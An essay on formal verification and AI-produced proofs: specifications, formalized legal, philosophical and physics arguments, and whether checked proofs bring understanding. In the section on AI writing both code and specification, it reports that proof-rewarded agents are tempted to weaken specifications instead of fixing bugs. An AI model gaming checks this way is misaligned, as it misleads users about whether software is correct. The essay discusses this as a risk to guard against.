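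These proofs assume a simpler environment than most real ones. Each program runs as a single thread, in a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers have other kinds of processor, which run different machine code. In the same month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is far more common than RISC-V and harder to model.

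Both projects still require trust in a model. Keles notes that machine-level proofs depend on descriptions of the processor and of Linux, which themselves need checking. Other projects rely on similar assumptions. For one that also involves RISC-V, the Ethereum Foundation lists what users must trust besides the proofs, including the official description of the processor, the tools that translate it and the code into Lean, and the statements of the theorems.

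Never crashing is also a narrow property. A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy most specifications of this kind, unless an assertion required more. An image library could swap red and blue without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults like this, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because they seldom cause a visible failure, and a proof that the program never crashes does not rule them out.

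The project went further for one program. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's format. That is much closer to what users want, but the standard is written in English, so the proof depends on formalizing it faithfully.

### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people want, but there are ways to find out that it does not. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of DEFLATE in Coq, partly because the published standard is hard to read and easy to misunderstand. There was no earlier formal version to compare it with, so Senjak tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compression programs.

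Anthropic and Theorem similarly had an interpreter for part of Python generated in Rust, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To test whether it actually behaved like CPython, they ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and OpenNET describes the remaining roughly 850 programs as known edge cases.

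A slow, simple program can sometimes serve as the specification for a fast one. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, and asked an AI for a version that used memory differently but always gave the same result. The AI produced about 70 lines of code and proof. A reader only has to understand the three lines, and can run them on examples to see what they do. This works well for sorting or searching, where a simple version is easy to write, but is less helpful for a web browser.

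It also helps to invent bad programs and check whether the specification excludes them, as with the compressor that compressed nothing. A related test is to look for at least one input that meets the specification's assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers giving the AI translator Kimina the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. Kimina's Lean version made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A software specification has the same defect if no real input meets its conditions, and trying to supply one example would reveal the problem.

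Experts make mistakes in this work too. The verification tool Veil found an inconsistency in an earlier verification of Rabia, a protocol that helps several computers agree on a shared record. According to de Moura, it had gone unnoticed across two other tools.

### When AI writes both the code and the specification

Kleppmann considers proofs an ideal task for AI because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model can try again. Specifications have no such safeguard. Suppose a user asks for a list of customers by age, meaning oldest first, and an AI takes this to mean youngest first. If it writes both the program and the specification, they will agree, and the proof will be valid. If somebody else had written the specification, the proof would probably have failed and exposed the misunderstanding.

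Training can make this worse because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the specification instead of fixing the bug. They also cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some of the specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

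The danger depends on where the specification comes from. In the 123-library project, it came from tests that existed before anyone asked Claude for a proof, so Claude could not quietly choose an easier goal. The AI that wrote lean-zip also had to satisfy zlib's existing test suite and published format. New software often has neither, so the only independent source of the specification is the person who wants the program.

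AI can help that person by proposing properties. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer properties that existing code should satisfy and then test them, which exposed bugs in popular Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas. They checked the findings extensively by hand, because a failed test can also mean that the agent inferred the wrong property.

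Such checking takes time, and Keles doubts that it can keep up with the software AI produces. Keles's rough guess is that AI may have multiplied the amount of supposedly verified software by a thousand, whereas seL4 and CompCert earned their reputations through years of scrutiny by specialists. In the Rust project, Klaus and colleagues left the design of specifications to people and used AI for individual proofs. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications as well, but thinks a person will still have to read them and confirm that they express what was meant.

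That person can often judge a specification without being able to write the program. A reader doesn't need to understand Huffman coding to read lean-zip's main theorem, or to notice that a program could satisfy it by doing nothing. Judging whether a list of theorems is complete is harder, because it requires knowing everything people rely on the software to do. An experienced programmer can make a good attempt at such a list for a compression library, but nobody yet knows how to write one for the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

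## Law, philosophy, science and other informal reasoning

Courts, hospitals and governments rely mostly on arguments that nobody has written in a formal language. Such an argument can fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, or because a premise is false. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. "All fish live in trees, and salmon are fish, so salmon live in trees" is valid, even though salmon don't live in trees.

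A proof assistant checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *EconCSLib* (2026), which presents a Lean library for research on economics and computation, calls a statement that compiles correct "up to its assumed premises". In most of mathematics those premises are a few widely accepted axioms, but in other subjects people often disagree about the premises themselves.

### An argument about a hospital policy

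Suppose a hospital is considering sending patients home a day earlier after hip surgery. A manager argues that long stays expose patients to infections and that the new policy shortens stays, so it will help patients. This sounds reasonable but isn't valid, because a patient could avoid an infection and then have a bad fall at home. Anyone who tried to formalize the argument would get stuck between "shorter stays" and "help", and would have to add something like premises 1 and 3 here:

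1. Any policy that shortens stays without increasing deaths or readmissions helps patients.
2. Early discharge shortens stays.
3. Early discharge does not increase deaths or readmissions.

Therefore early discharge helps patients. In Lean, with `Safe` for "does not increase deaths or readmissions", the argument looks like this:

```
theorem policy_helps (Policy : Type) (early : Policy)
    (Shorter Safe Helps : Policy → Prop)
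    (h1 : ∀ x, Shorter x → Safe x → Helps x)
    (h2 : Shorter early) (h3 : Safe early) :
    Helps early :=
  h1 early h2 h3
```

The kernel applies premise 1 to the policy, then to premises 2 and 3, and accepts the proof. The list of axioms is empty because the premises are part of the proved statement, which is only that the policy helps if they hold.

The hospital's board members are unlikely to dispute those three applications, but they may well dispute premise 3 if the evidence comes from another hospital, where nurses visited every patient at home. They may also reject premise 1, because a policy could meet both its conditions and still leave patients in more pain or their families with more work. And "helps patients" could mean that the average patient is better off or that no patient is worse off. A policy can easily achieve the first without the second.

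The manager could try to avoid the dispute over premise 1 by defining "helps" as "shortens stays without increasing deaths or readmissions". Premise 1 would then be true by definition, but the conclusion would only repeat premises 2 and 3. Board members who care about pain would reply that this isn't what they mean by "helps". The kernel can't settle that disagreement, because it would accept the same proof with `Harms` in place of `Helps`.

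Writing the argument out was still useful. The original version left out what happens to patients at home, which is probably the most important question about the policy.

### Contradictory axioms for the existence of God

Philosophical arguments are often much harder to follow than the manager's. In a manuscript from 1970, Kurt Gödel tried to prove that God exists, using modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In this logic, a statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world. His basic concept is the positive property, which he described with axioms instead of defining it. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Gödel argued that such a being is possible, and that if it is possible, it must exist.

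Leo-II, an automated theorem prover, found that Gödel's axioms and definitions contradict each other. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, trace the problem to the definition of an essence. For Gödel, a property is an essence of a thing if it entails all of that thing's properties, and one property entails another if, necessarily, everything that has the one has the other. He forgot to require that the thing itself have the property. The contradiction can be reached like this:

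1. Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself. This property therefore entails every other property, because there can be no counterexample.
2. So it is an essence of everything.
3. By Gödel's definition, a thing necessarily exists if each of its essences must have an instance, that is, something that has it.
4. The axioms imply that necessary existence is a positive property and that every positive property could have an instance. So in some possible world, something necessarily exists.
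5. In that world, by steps 2 and 3, something is not identical to itself, which is impossible.

When the logician Dana Scott transcribed Gödel's notes, he added the missing requirement, which blocks step 2. Philosophers had not noticed how much depended on this small change. Leo-II found the property in step 1 by what Kirchner and his co-authors call "blind-guessing", which substitutes expressions without guidance from the rest of the problem.

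Scott's version has a different problem. Its premises imply that everything true is necessarily true, a result logicians call modal collapse. It would mean that nothing could have happened otherwise, and arguably that nobody has free will. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already shown this collapse by hand, and automated provers quickly confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed the argument to avoid it. Computer checks showed that both new versions are valid and free of the collapse, although Anderson's allows more than one God-like being.

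*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) translates thirty files of this work from Isabelle into Lean and lists the assumptions behind every theorem. Scott's conclusion needs only a weak assumption about possible worlds, namely that if world A is possible relative to world B, then B is possible relative to A. According to Benzmüller, a prover can show which axioms an argument uses, whether they are consistent and whether they lead to modal collapse. It can't show whether necessary existence is a positive property, so an atheist can accept the Lean proof as valid and still reject that axiom.

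### Assumptions hidden in the logic

People who formalize a philosophical argument also have to choose a logic, and their proof assistant may already determine part of that choice. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, worry that users will treat such choices as neutral. In modal logic, doing so can lead to serious errors.

Suppose someone adds an operator `Necessarily` to Lean that turns one proposition into another. The propositions that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Paris is the capital of France are both true, so each implies the other, and Lean's axiom of propositional extensionality makes them equal. If it is necessary that 2 + 2 = 4, it is therefore also necessary that Paris is the capital of France. This is modal collapse, and deriving it requires no premise about God.

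Benzmüller avoids this by representing a modal proposition as a function that takes a possible world and returns an ordinary proposition. The two examples are then different functions, because in some worlds France has another capital. The kernel would accept proofs written either way, so a person has to know that this representation is needed.

### A paradox in a theory of abstract objects

The philosopher Edward Zalta developed a theory of abstract objects, such as numbers, possible worlds and fictional characters. It distinguishes two ways of having a property. Ordinary objects exemplify their properties, while abstract objects can also encode properties. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but doesn't exemplify it, since he never solved a real case. According to the theory, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties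 that meet it.

This makes it easy to construct a paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let a be an abstract object that encodes K and nothing else.

- If a exemplifies K, then a encodes a property that it does not exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it does not exemplify K.
- If a does not exemplify K, then a encodes a property that it does not exemplify, namely K. So it exemplifies K.

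Zalta knew about this paradox, and the theory's grammar ruled out expressions like the one that defines K. Then Daniel Kirchner represented the theory in Isabelle and found that the paradox could return through descriptions, which are phrases of the form "the object that …". The grammar had not ruled out the problematic expressions inside descriptions. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) reported the problem. The revised theory permits such expressions but no longer assumes that each one stands for a property.

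Zalta's theory and Gödel's manuscript were both inconsistent. Inconsistency is the one fault in a set of premises that a formal proof can expose without any information about the world. If the premises are consistent, a prover can still show which of them the conclusion needs. Paul Oppenheimer and Zalta had reconstructed Anselm's medieval argument for the existence of God with three premises, and the prover Prover9 derived the conclusion from just one of them, so critics of that version now know which premise to dispute.

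### A missing condition in particle physics

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of fields that gives other particles their mass. Some physicists study models with two. Such a model is stable only if its potential, a form of energy, never falls below some fixed value. In their 2006 paper *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues published what became a standard test for stability.

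They wrote the potential as

> V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k)

where K₀ is a size that can be any positive number, and k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) is a point at a distance of at most 1 from the origin. J₂ and J₄ depend on the model. For large K₀ the second term dominates, so the original test required that for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add this result to a Lean library for physics and found that it was false. The counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². It passes the test, because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ has to be 0. Where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value of V for a given k is −J₂²/(4J₄). With k₃ = 0 and k₂ as negative as the limit on distance allows, this gives:

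| k₁ | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −4.75 |
| 0.99 | −49.75 |
| 0.999 | −499.75 |

For each k the potential has a floor, but the floors get lower without limit as k₁ approaches 1, so no single floor works for every k. In English, "for every k there is a floor" is easy to confuse with "there is a floor for every k", meaning one floor that works for all of them. Lean treats these as different statements and will not accept a proof of the weaker one as a proof of the stronger.

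Tooby-Smith chose this paper because an error seemed unlikely, and believes the error is the first nontrivial one that formalization has exposed in a physics paper. Maniatis and colleagues have since added the missing condition, that J₂² is at most some constant times J₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, and thank Tooby-Smith in a footnote. The error probably did little practical damage, because it affects only models on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists test stability with J₄ alone.

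In the paper, Tooby-Smith calls the formalization's starting definitions and parameters "inputs" and everything derived from them "results". The formula for the potential is an input. Lean can show that a potential of this form is stable, but physicists need experiments to find out whether nature has a second Higgs doublet.

### Law as a program

Some laws, such as the rules for taxes and family benefits, are already close to being programs because they specify how to calculate an amount from facts about a household. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for such rules, in which a lawyer and a programmer translate the legal text together, paragraph by paragraph.

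Statutes usually give a general rule first and exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free. A later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for some married couples, and another removes the benefit from anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years. Learning one more fact about the seller can overturn a conclusion. Adding a premise to a valid argument in Lean never overturns its conclusion, so a Lean version would have to build every exception into the general rule. Catala instead uses a default logic, in which a rule applies unless an exception does, so the code can follow the same order as the law.

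Merigoux and colleagues programmed the whole calculation of French family benefits and compared it with the code behind the official online simulator. The simulator had missed a special rule, clearly stated in the law, for families with one child in France's overseas territories.

Date calculations have exposed ambiguities in the law. In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) show that when two years are added to 29 February 2004, Java's standard date library returns 28 February 2006 and a common Unix tool returns 1 March. Three articles of French law on housing benefits compare a person's age with a limit, but none of the code's authors could tell from the articles when someone born on 29 February reaches that age. They chose 1 March and tried to contact the government agencies responsible. They think it would be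 better to calculate the benefit both ways and pay the higher amount, since French social security law generally favours the recipient.

They also built a tool that tries to prove that a calculation gives the same answer whichever way one rounds the dates. If it fails, it reports which dates may cause a difference. This works because there are only two ways to round. Programmers make other choices that are harder to notice. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes how researchers who had no access to the official code, and so rebuilt the housing-benefit program, found three types of small choices that had gone unnoticed.

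Someone also has to judge whether the program matches the law, much as mathematicians judge whether a formal statement is faithful. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students a Catala version of part of Section 121 in which they had deliberately reversed an inequality. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, and two of those seven found the mistake. The researchers consider this encouraging for people who had never programmed, but the other five missed a serious error in code they felt able to certify.

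### Open texture

Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to areas of law that require little human judgement, but much of the law requires more. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. Reading the rule more closely does not settle the disagreement, because whoever wrote it may never have thought about roller skates.

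A programmer could formalize the rule in two ways. One is to define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor. A computer could then decide every case, but this would replace the law with a more rigid one that bans disabled visitors on mobility scooters. The other is to leave `Vehicle` undefined and let a judge supply the premise "a mobility scooter is a vehicle" or its negation. The rest of the argument is then trivial to check, but the judge still has to decide whether a scooter counts as a vehicle, as judges did before.

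The problem with 29 February was easier because the tool could check every possible reading. Nobody can list everything that people might one day bring into a park, or every reason for letting it in. Hart thought that leaving some questions open was also useful, since a court can decide them once it knows what is at stake. Layman Allen, an early advocate of using symbolic logic to draft laws, likewise wrote in 1956 that gap-filling by courts "cannot and should not be entirely eliminated", as Merigoux and colleagues report.

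### Disputed concepts in ethics

In law, a court eventually decides whether a scooter is a vehicle, and other courts can follow the decision. Ethics has no such authority. Suppose an early discharge policy benefits 95 of every 100 patients and harms the other five. Someone who defines "help" by total benefit may be able to prove that the policy helps, while someone who gives priority to the worst-off patients may be able to prove that it doesn't. Both proofs can pass the kernel because they use the same word for different concepts.

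Mathematicians can test a definition on cases where they already know the answer, as they did with the zeta function. People can test definitions of help or fairness in the same way, but they often disagree about the test cases too. Someone who thinks the five injured patients settle the matter will reject any definition that ignores them, while an opponent will see that conflict as a reason to distrust the example. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested", because arguing about their proper use is part of using them.

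Formalization can still prevent people from switching between the two meanings of "help" partway through an argument. It can also show that someone's moral principles contradict each other, just as it showed that Gödel's axioms did, but it does not show which principle to give up.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Premise 3 of the hospital argument, that early discharge is safe, has to come from evidence. Even the results of an excellent trial do not entail it, because the patients in the trial may have been lucky or unusually healthy. If deductive validity were the only standard, nobody could conclude anything about future patients from past ones.

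Probability theory offers a way to make such reasoning explicit. Let H be the hypothesis that early discharge is safe and E the evidence, a favourable trial. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H in light of E:

> P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

Suppose a surgeon thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a policy of sending patients home early is safe. The surgeon also thinks a trial would be favourable 80 percent of the time if the policy is safe and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. After a favourable trial, the surgeon's probability that the policy is safe should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.035), or about 87 percent. A nurse who agrees about the trial but started at 5 percent should end up at about 46 percent. If the surgeon then learns that the doctors running the trial chose which patients went home early, a favourable result from an unsafe policy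 might seem more likely, say 20 percent instead of 5. The surgeon's probability should then fall from 87 percent to about 63 percent.

A proof assistant can check Bayes's theorem and all of this arithmetic. The argument is now deductive, but its conclusion has become that the policy is probably safe given certain numbers, and the kernel cannot check whether those numbers are right. The calculation shows where the surgeon and the nurse disagree, and that both could accept the trial yet reach different conclusions.

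The formula also includes only the possibilities that somebody thought of. Before the surgeon learned how the doctors had chosen the patients, nothing in it showed that this information was missing. The larger decision about whether to adopt the policy has the same problem. Pain, the work left to families and the cost of home visits may all matter, while the colour of the discharge form presumably doesn't. People learn to judge what is relevant from experience with hospitals and patients, and nobody has written down rules that would let a clerk make the same judgments.

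### How much the separation achieves

These examples suggest that formal proof misses the hardest part of advanced reasoning. The hospital proof has three trivial steps, and everything a board would want to discuss is in its premises. Gödel took the idea of a positive property from Leibniz and had to choose axioms for it, whereas a program could find the contradiction in those axioms by guessing. This view fits Commons's scale, where the highest orders involve creating new paradigms and fields. It is also a reason for care with formal proofs outside mathematics, since a check mark beside `Helps early` could easily make the board's decision seem more authoritative than its premises justify.

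The opposing view is that separating the premises from the reasoning is a major achievement. Experts had studied Gödel's argument for decades without seeing that its original axioms were contradictory, and physicists had used the stability paper for twenty years despite its error. Both mistakes were in the part that a computer can check. Once the premises are listed, people can examine the ones they know about without having to understand the whole argument. A statistician can assess whether early discharge is safe, and patients can say whether a shorter stay is worth more pain. If some premises are uncertain, probabilities can show how much the conclusion depends on each.

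Each view is right about some arguments. The separation helps most when the reasoning is long and the premises are short and familiar, as in the physics example. It helps much less when the reasoning is short and the difficulty is in the premises, as in most arguments about policy or ethics, and probably in many about whether an AI system's plan is a good idea. The separation is also becoming cheap. *EconCSLib* puts the cost of formalizing one economics paper at about a week's use of a $200-a-month AI subscription.

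How much breaking an argument into steps helps a less capable judge also depends on the premises. Someone who could not have designed a discharge policy can still investigate the claim that "early discharge does not increase readmissions." But most practical arguments also depend on something like "we have considered everything that matters," usually without stating it. Judging that premise requires knowing the subject well enough to notice what the author left out, and stating it as a separate step does not make this any easier.

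## What is missing when a proof is checked but not understood

When the number theorist André Weil was young, he hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Later he hoped to read and understand someone else's proof, and by 1991, in his eighties, he would have been content just to learn that one existed. *Bernhard Riemann* (2026), an essay for the bicentenary of Riemann's birth, recalls Weil's remarks about these hopes. The Lean proof of November 2026 would have fulfilled only the last one. Trusting the checkers is enough to know that the hypothesis follows from Lean's axioms, but not to understand why it does.

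A domino puzzle shows the difference. Removing two opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover them all. A SAT solver can search through the arrangements and produce a proof that none works. Someone who knows only that a checker accepted this proof knows that this board cannot be covered.

There is also a much shorter proof. Every domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour left and only 30 of the other. Anyone who follows this argument also knows that the answer is the same for a square board of any size, and for any two missing squares of the same colour. They may start to wonder what happens when one missing square is black and the other white. (On an ordinary chessboard, dominoes can then always cover the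 rest.)

### Tymoczko and Burge on trusting a computer

Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 objection to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was about how people know the theorem, not about whether it is true. Ordinary proofs, he argued, are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and check it. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the proof.
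2. Mathematicians therefore accept that part because they believe that the computer worked properly.
3. People learn from experience whether computers work properly.

So people's knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experience, as knowledge in physics does. Philosophers call such knowledge empirical, as opposed to a priori knowledge, whose justification does not depend on experience.

Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague named Simon. After publishing many ordinary proofs, Simon begins to announce theorems whose proofs are too long to write out, and assures everyone that he has checked them. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought people do the same kind of thing when they accept a theorem because a computer has checked it, although they have better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon.

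The Riemann proof only partly fits this story. Simon's colleagues had only his word, whereas Sutherland, Rubinstein and others had the proof itself and ran several checkers on different machines. But experimenters also repeat measurements with different instruments, so these checks hardly count against Tymoczko's view that the knowledge is partly empirical.

The philosopher Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make knowledge empirical. He distinguished a justification from what a person needs in order to have it. Somebody reading a long proof needs to see the page and remember the earlier lines, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. If it were, every long proof would be empirical. Burge thought testimony could work similarly. People are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, provided they understand it and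 have no reason for doubt. A computer's output ultimately comes from rational people, so the entitlement can extend to computers.

Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which makes it a good test of this reply. On Burge's account, people could be entitled to trust the two programs at first, but they lost that entitlement once they had reason to suspect a bug. Anyone who knew about the bugs of July 2026 had some reason to doubt the Riemann proof too. Evidence from experience, such as bug fixes, tests and the results of other checkers, removed that doubt. Burge could say that this evidence only restored the original entitlement and is not itself the justification. He may be right that knowledge from a computer can be a priori, but people convinced by Sutherland's logs probably relied on experience more directly.

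Human proofs can have this empirical element too. Mathematicians who used the classification of finite simple groups trusted its hundred or so authors. Settling the dispute would still not give anyone the second proof about the dominoes.

### Whether ordinary proofs are sketches of formal ones

The short proof about the dominoes leaves out details, such as why a domino always covers both colours. Some philosophers think that such a proof is a sketch of a formal one, or at least that it is correct only because a formal one exists. If so, a person with a formal proof has everything the ordinary proof was meant to provide, as far as correctness goes.

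Jody Azzouni argued in 2004 that ordinary proofs indicate formal derivations. He wanted to explain why mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct much more than other people agree about arguments. Each doubt about a proof can be answered with a smaller step, until nothing is left to disagree about. For example, if somebody doubts the claim about colours, we can number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and call a square black if its row and column numbers add up to an even number. Moving one square along a row or column changes the sum by 1, so a domino always covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have sums of 2 and 16, so both are black.

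Mathematicians also agreed about proofs long before Frege published a formal language, so they can't have done so by consulting derivations. Azzouni's view allows for this, since a proof could indicate a derivation that nobody at the time could write. A harder problem, which Fenner Tanswell raised in 2015, is that an ordinary proof corresponds to many different derivations, and it is unclear which one the proof indicates. One could formalize the domino argument by adding row and column numbers, or by colouring the board one row at a time. Azzouni needs to explain what makes these the same argument, when two Lean proofs of one theorem can have almost nothing in common.

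Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon who helped to start Lean's mathematical library, defends a version of the view. He starts from the problem that one bad step ruins a formal proof. If an argument needs 10,000 steps and people get each one right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 22,000. An ordinary proof skips most of the steps, so it needs explaining how it can be good evidence that a formal one exists. In 2021 Avigad answered that mathematicians organize their work so that mistakes show up and do limited damage. They divide proofs into lemmas, try examples and approach the same fact from several directions. With the dominoes, for instance, one could try a 2 × 2 board, where the two remaining squares touch only at a corner. The gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits this account, because he and Taylor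 repaired it without giving up the general strategy.

On this view, a proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one, and Yacin Hamami has tried to say exactly what that means. Experts make large steps using rules they have learned, such as "count the squares of each colour". They or their textbooks once justified each rule by smaller steps, and those by smaller ones still. Repeatedly replacing every step with its justification should produce a formal proof without any new ideas. Fukui's magic-square paper failed this test because its last step had no justification to put in. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem passed, since the AI agents could build the formal proof from the existing literature, though it is hard to call a translation that runs to 13 million lines routine.

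In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle called Pythiagora that instantly and correctly answers any yes-or-no question in mathematics. Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster, because mathematicians would stop looking for proofs, and most mathematical knowledge is in the proofs. One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Failed attempts to prove it led to methods for studying primes, called sieves. If an oracle had told Goldbach in 1742 that his conjecture was true, mathematicians might never have developed them. Rav also argued that a formal derivation loses the meaning of the original proof, and that nobody can recover that meaning from the symbols.

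The dominoes support the first half of Rav's argument better than the second. The SAT solver's proof lacks the method of counting colours because the solver never used it. A Lean version of the short proof would contain a function that adds the row and column numbers, and a lemma that every domino covers one even square and one odd one. A reader who found that lemma could recover the idea. But in a library of 30,000 lemmas, nothing would mark it as the important one, and the kernel's acceptance of the proof would not help the reader find it.

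Much of this disagreement arises because Azzouni, Avigad and Hamami mostly want to know what makes a proof correct, while Rav wants to know what makes a correct proof valuable.

### Thurston on the purpose of proofs

William Thurston, a geometer who won a Fields Medal, thought that the purpose of mathematics was human understanding. In his 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he suggested that the controversy over the four-colour theorem came less from doubts about the theorem's truth than from people's wish to understand the proof. He also listed many ways of thinking about a derivative, among them the slope of a curve, a speed and the best straight-line approximation near a point. Mathlib's definition is based on the last of these. One can prove that the others agree with it, but a person who knew only the definition might not recognise that a speedometer shows a derivative.

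Thurston learned this partly from experience. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. He came to think his papers had given them results but not the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas and helping others use them.

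But understanding without complete proofs also causes trouble. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recalls a complaint from the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that this later work of Thurston's had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because it announced a major insight without sufficiently complete proofs. The paper distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce a long and complicated logical proof without grasping the ideas first. Now AI can produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. The paper concludes that OpenAI has answered the Navier–Stokes problem but not solved it.

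That conclusion depends on what "solved" means, but the loss they describe could be real. Five days before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that engineers can already simulate fluids well, so an answer would not radically change weather modeling. The hope was that the search for one would advance the subject. Some mathematicians now also use Lean to establish a claim to a theorem before they have written an explanation of it, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving people who produce a new "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they used to get for a new proof.

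### What people learned from two formalizations

Formalizing a proof can lead to understanding, depending on who does the work. Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of a theorem about what he and Dustin Clausen call liquid vector spaces. He still had "some small lingering doubts", and in 2020 he challenged Lean users to check it in what became the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Lean's developers report in a set of slides that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, making only minor corrections. Lean kept track of what remained to be proved, so people could work on one part without keeping the rest in mind.

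Scholze also learned that a simpler construction, found by Commelin, could replace one of the proof's most technical tools. And when the team had to formalize some convex geometry, he realized that his argument works because its central step turns a problem about real numbers that lacks convexity, a helpful geometric property, into one about whole numbers that has it. He had written a correct proof without fully understanding why it worked.

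Buzzard saw no such benefit in Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web quotes him saying that it "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". This was partly because there was less to learn. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the agents followed a 1995 exposition, which experts already understood, rather than the more modern route he has been formalizing. Another reason is that AI agents did the work, so no person had to struggle with each step as Commelin's team did. Buzzard's own project is meant to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will make one.

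### Explaining the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis proof had no earlier exposition. On the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A written version existed but was of little use. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge soon admitted his figure of 250,000 pages had been a joke and the real length was about 60,000.

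Explanations began to appear within a day, most of them incomplete:

| Exposition | Date | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's working guide | 21 November, expanded the next day | 265 pages that reduce the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of them proved outright |
| Liu's written proof | Late November | Nearly 700 pages, offered as a complete proof |
| Holtz's short derivation | 2 December | The analytic part of the argument, without a proof of the main arithmetic bound |

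Rubinstein wrote the guide with three AI systems, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it leaves unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on that guide and on Sernau's shorter Lean proof. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) takes the order of its argument from Sernau's readable edition but does not rely on the Lean code for any step. Liu also had help from AI. The Lean proof guarantees the theorem but not Liu's text, so mathematicians will have to check the text in the usual way.

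The overall strategy is easier to describe than those lengths suggest. Mathematicians can predict a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x, and the difference between the actual sum and the prediction is called the remainder. If there were a zero to the right of the critical line (real part 1/2), the remainder would sometimes be fairly large. Proving that the remainder never gets that large therefore rules out zeros to the right, and a symmetry then rules out zeros to the left.

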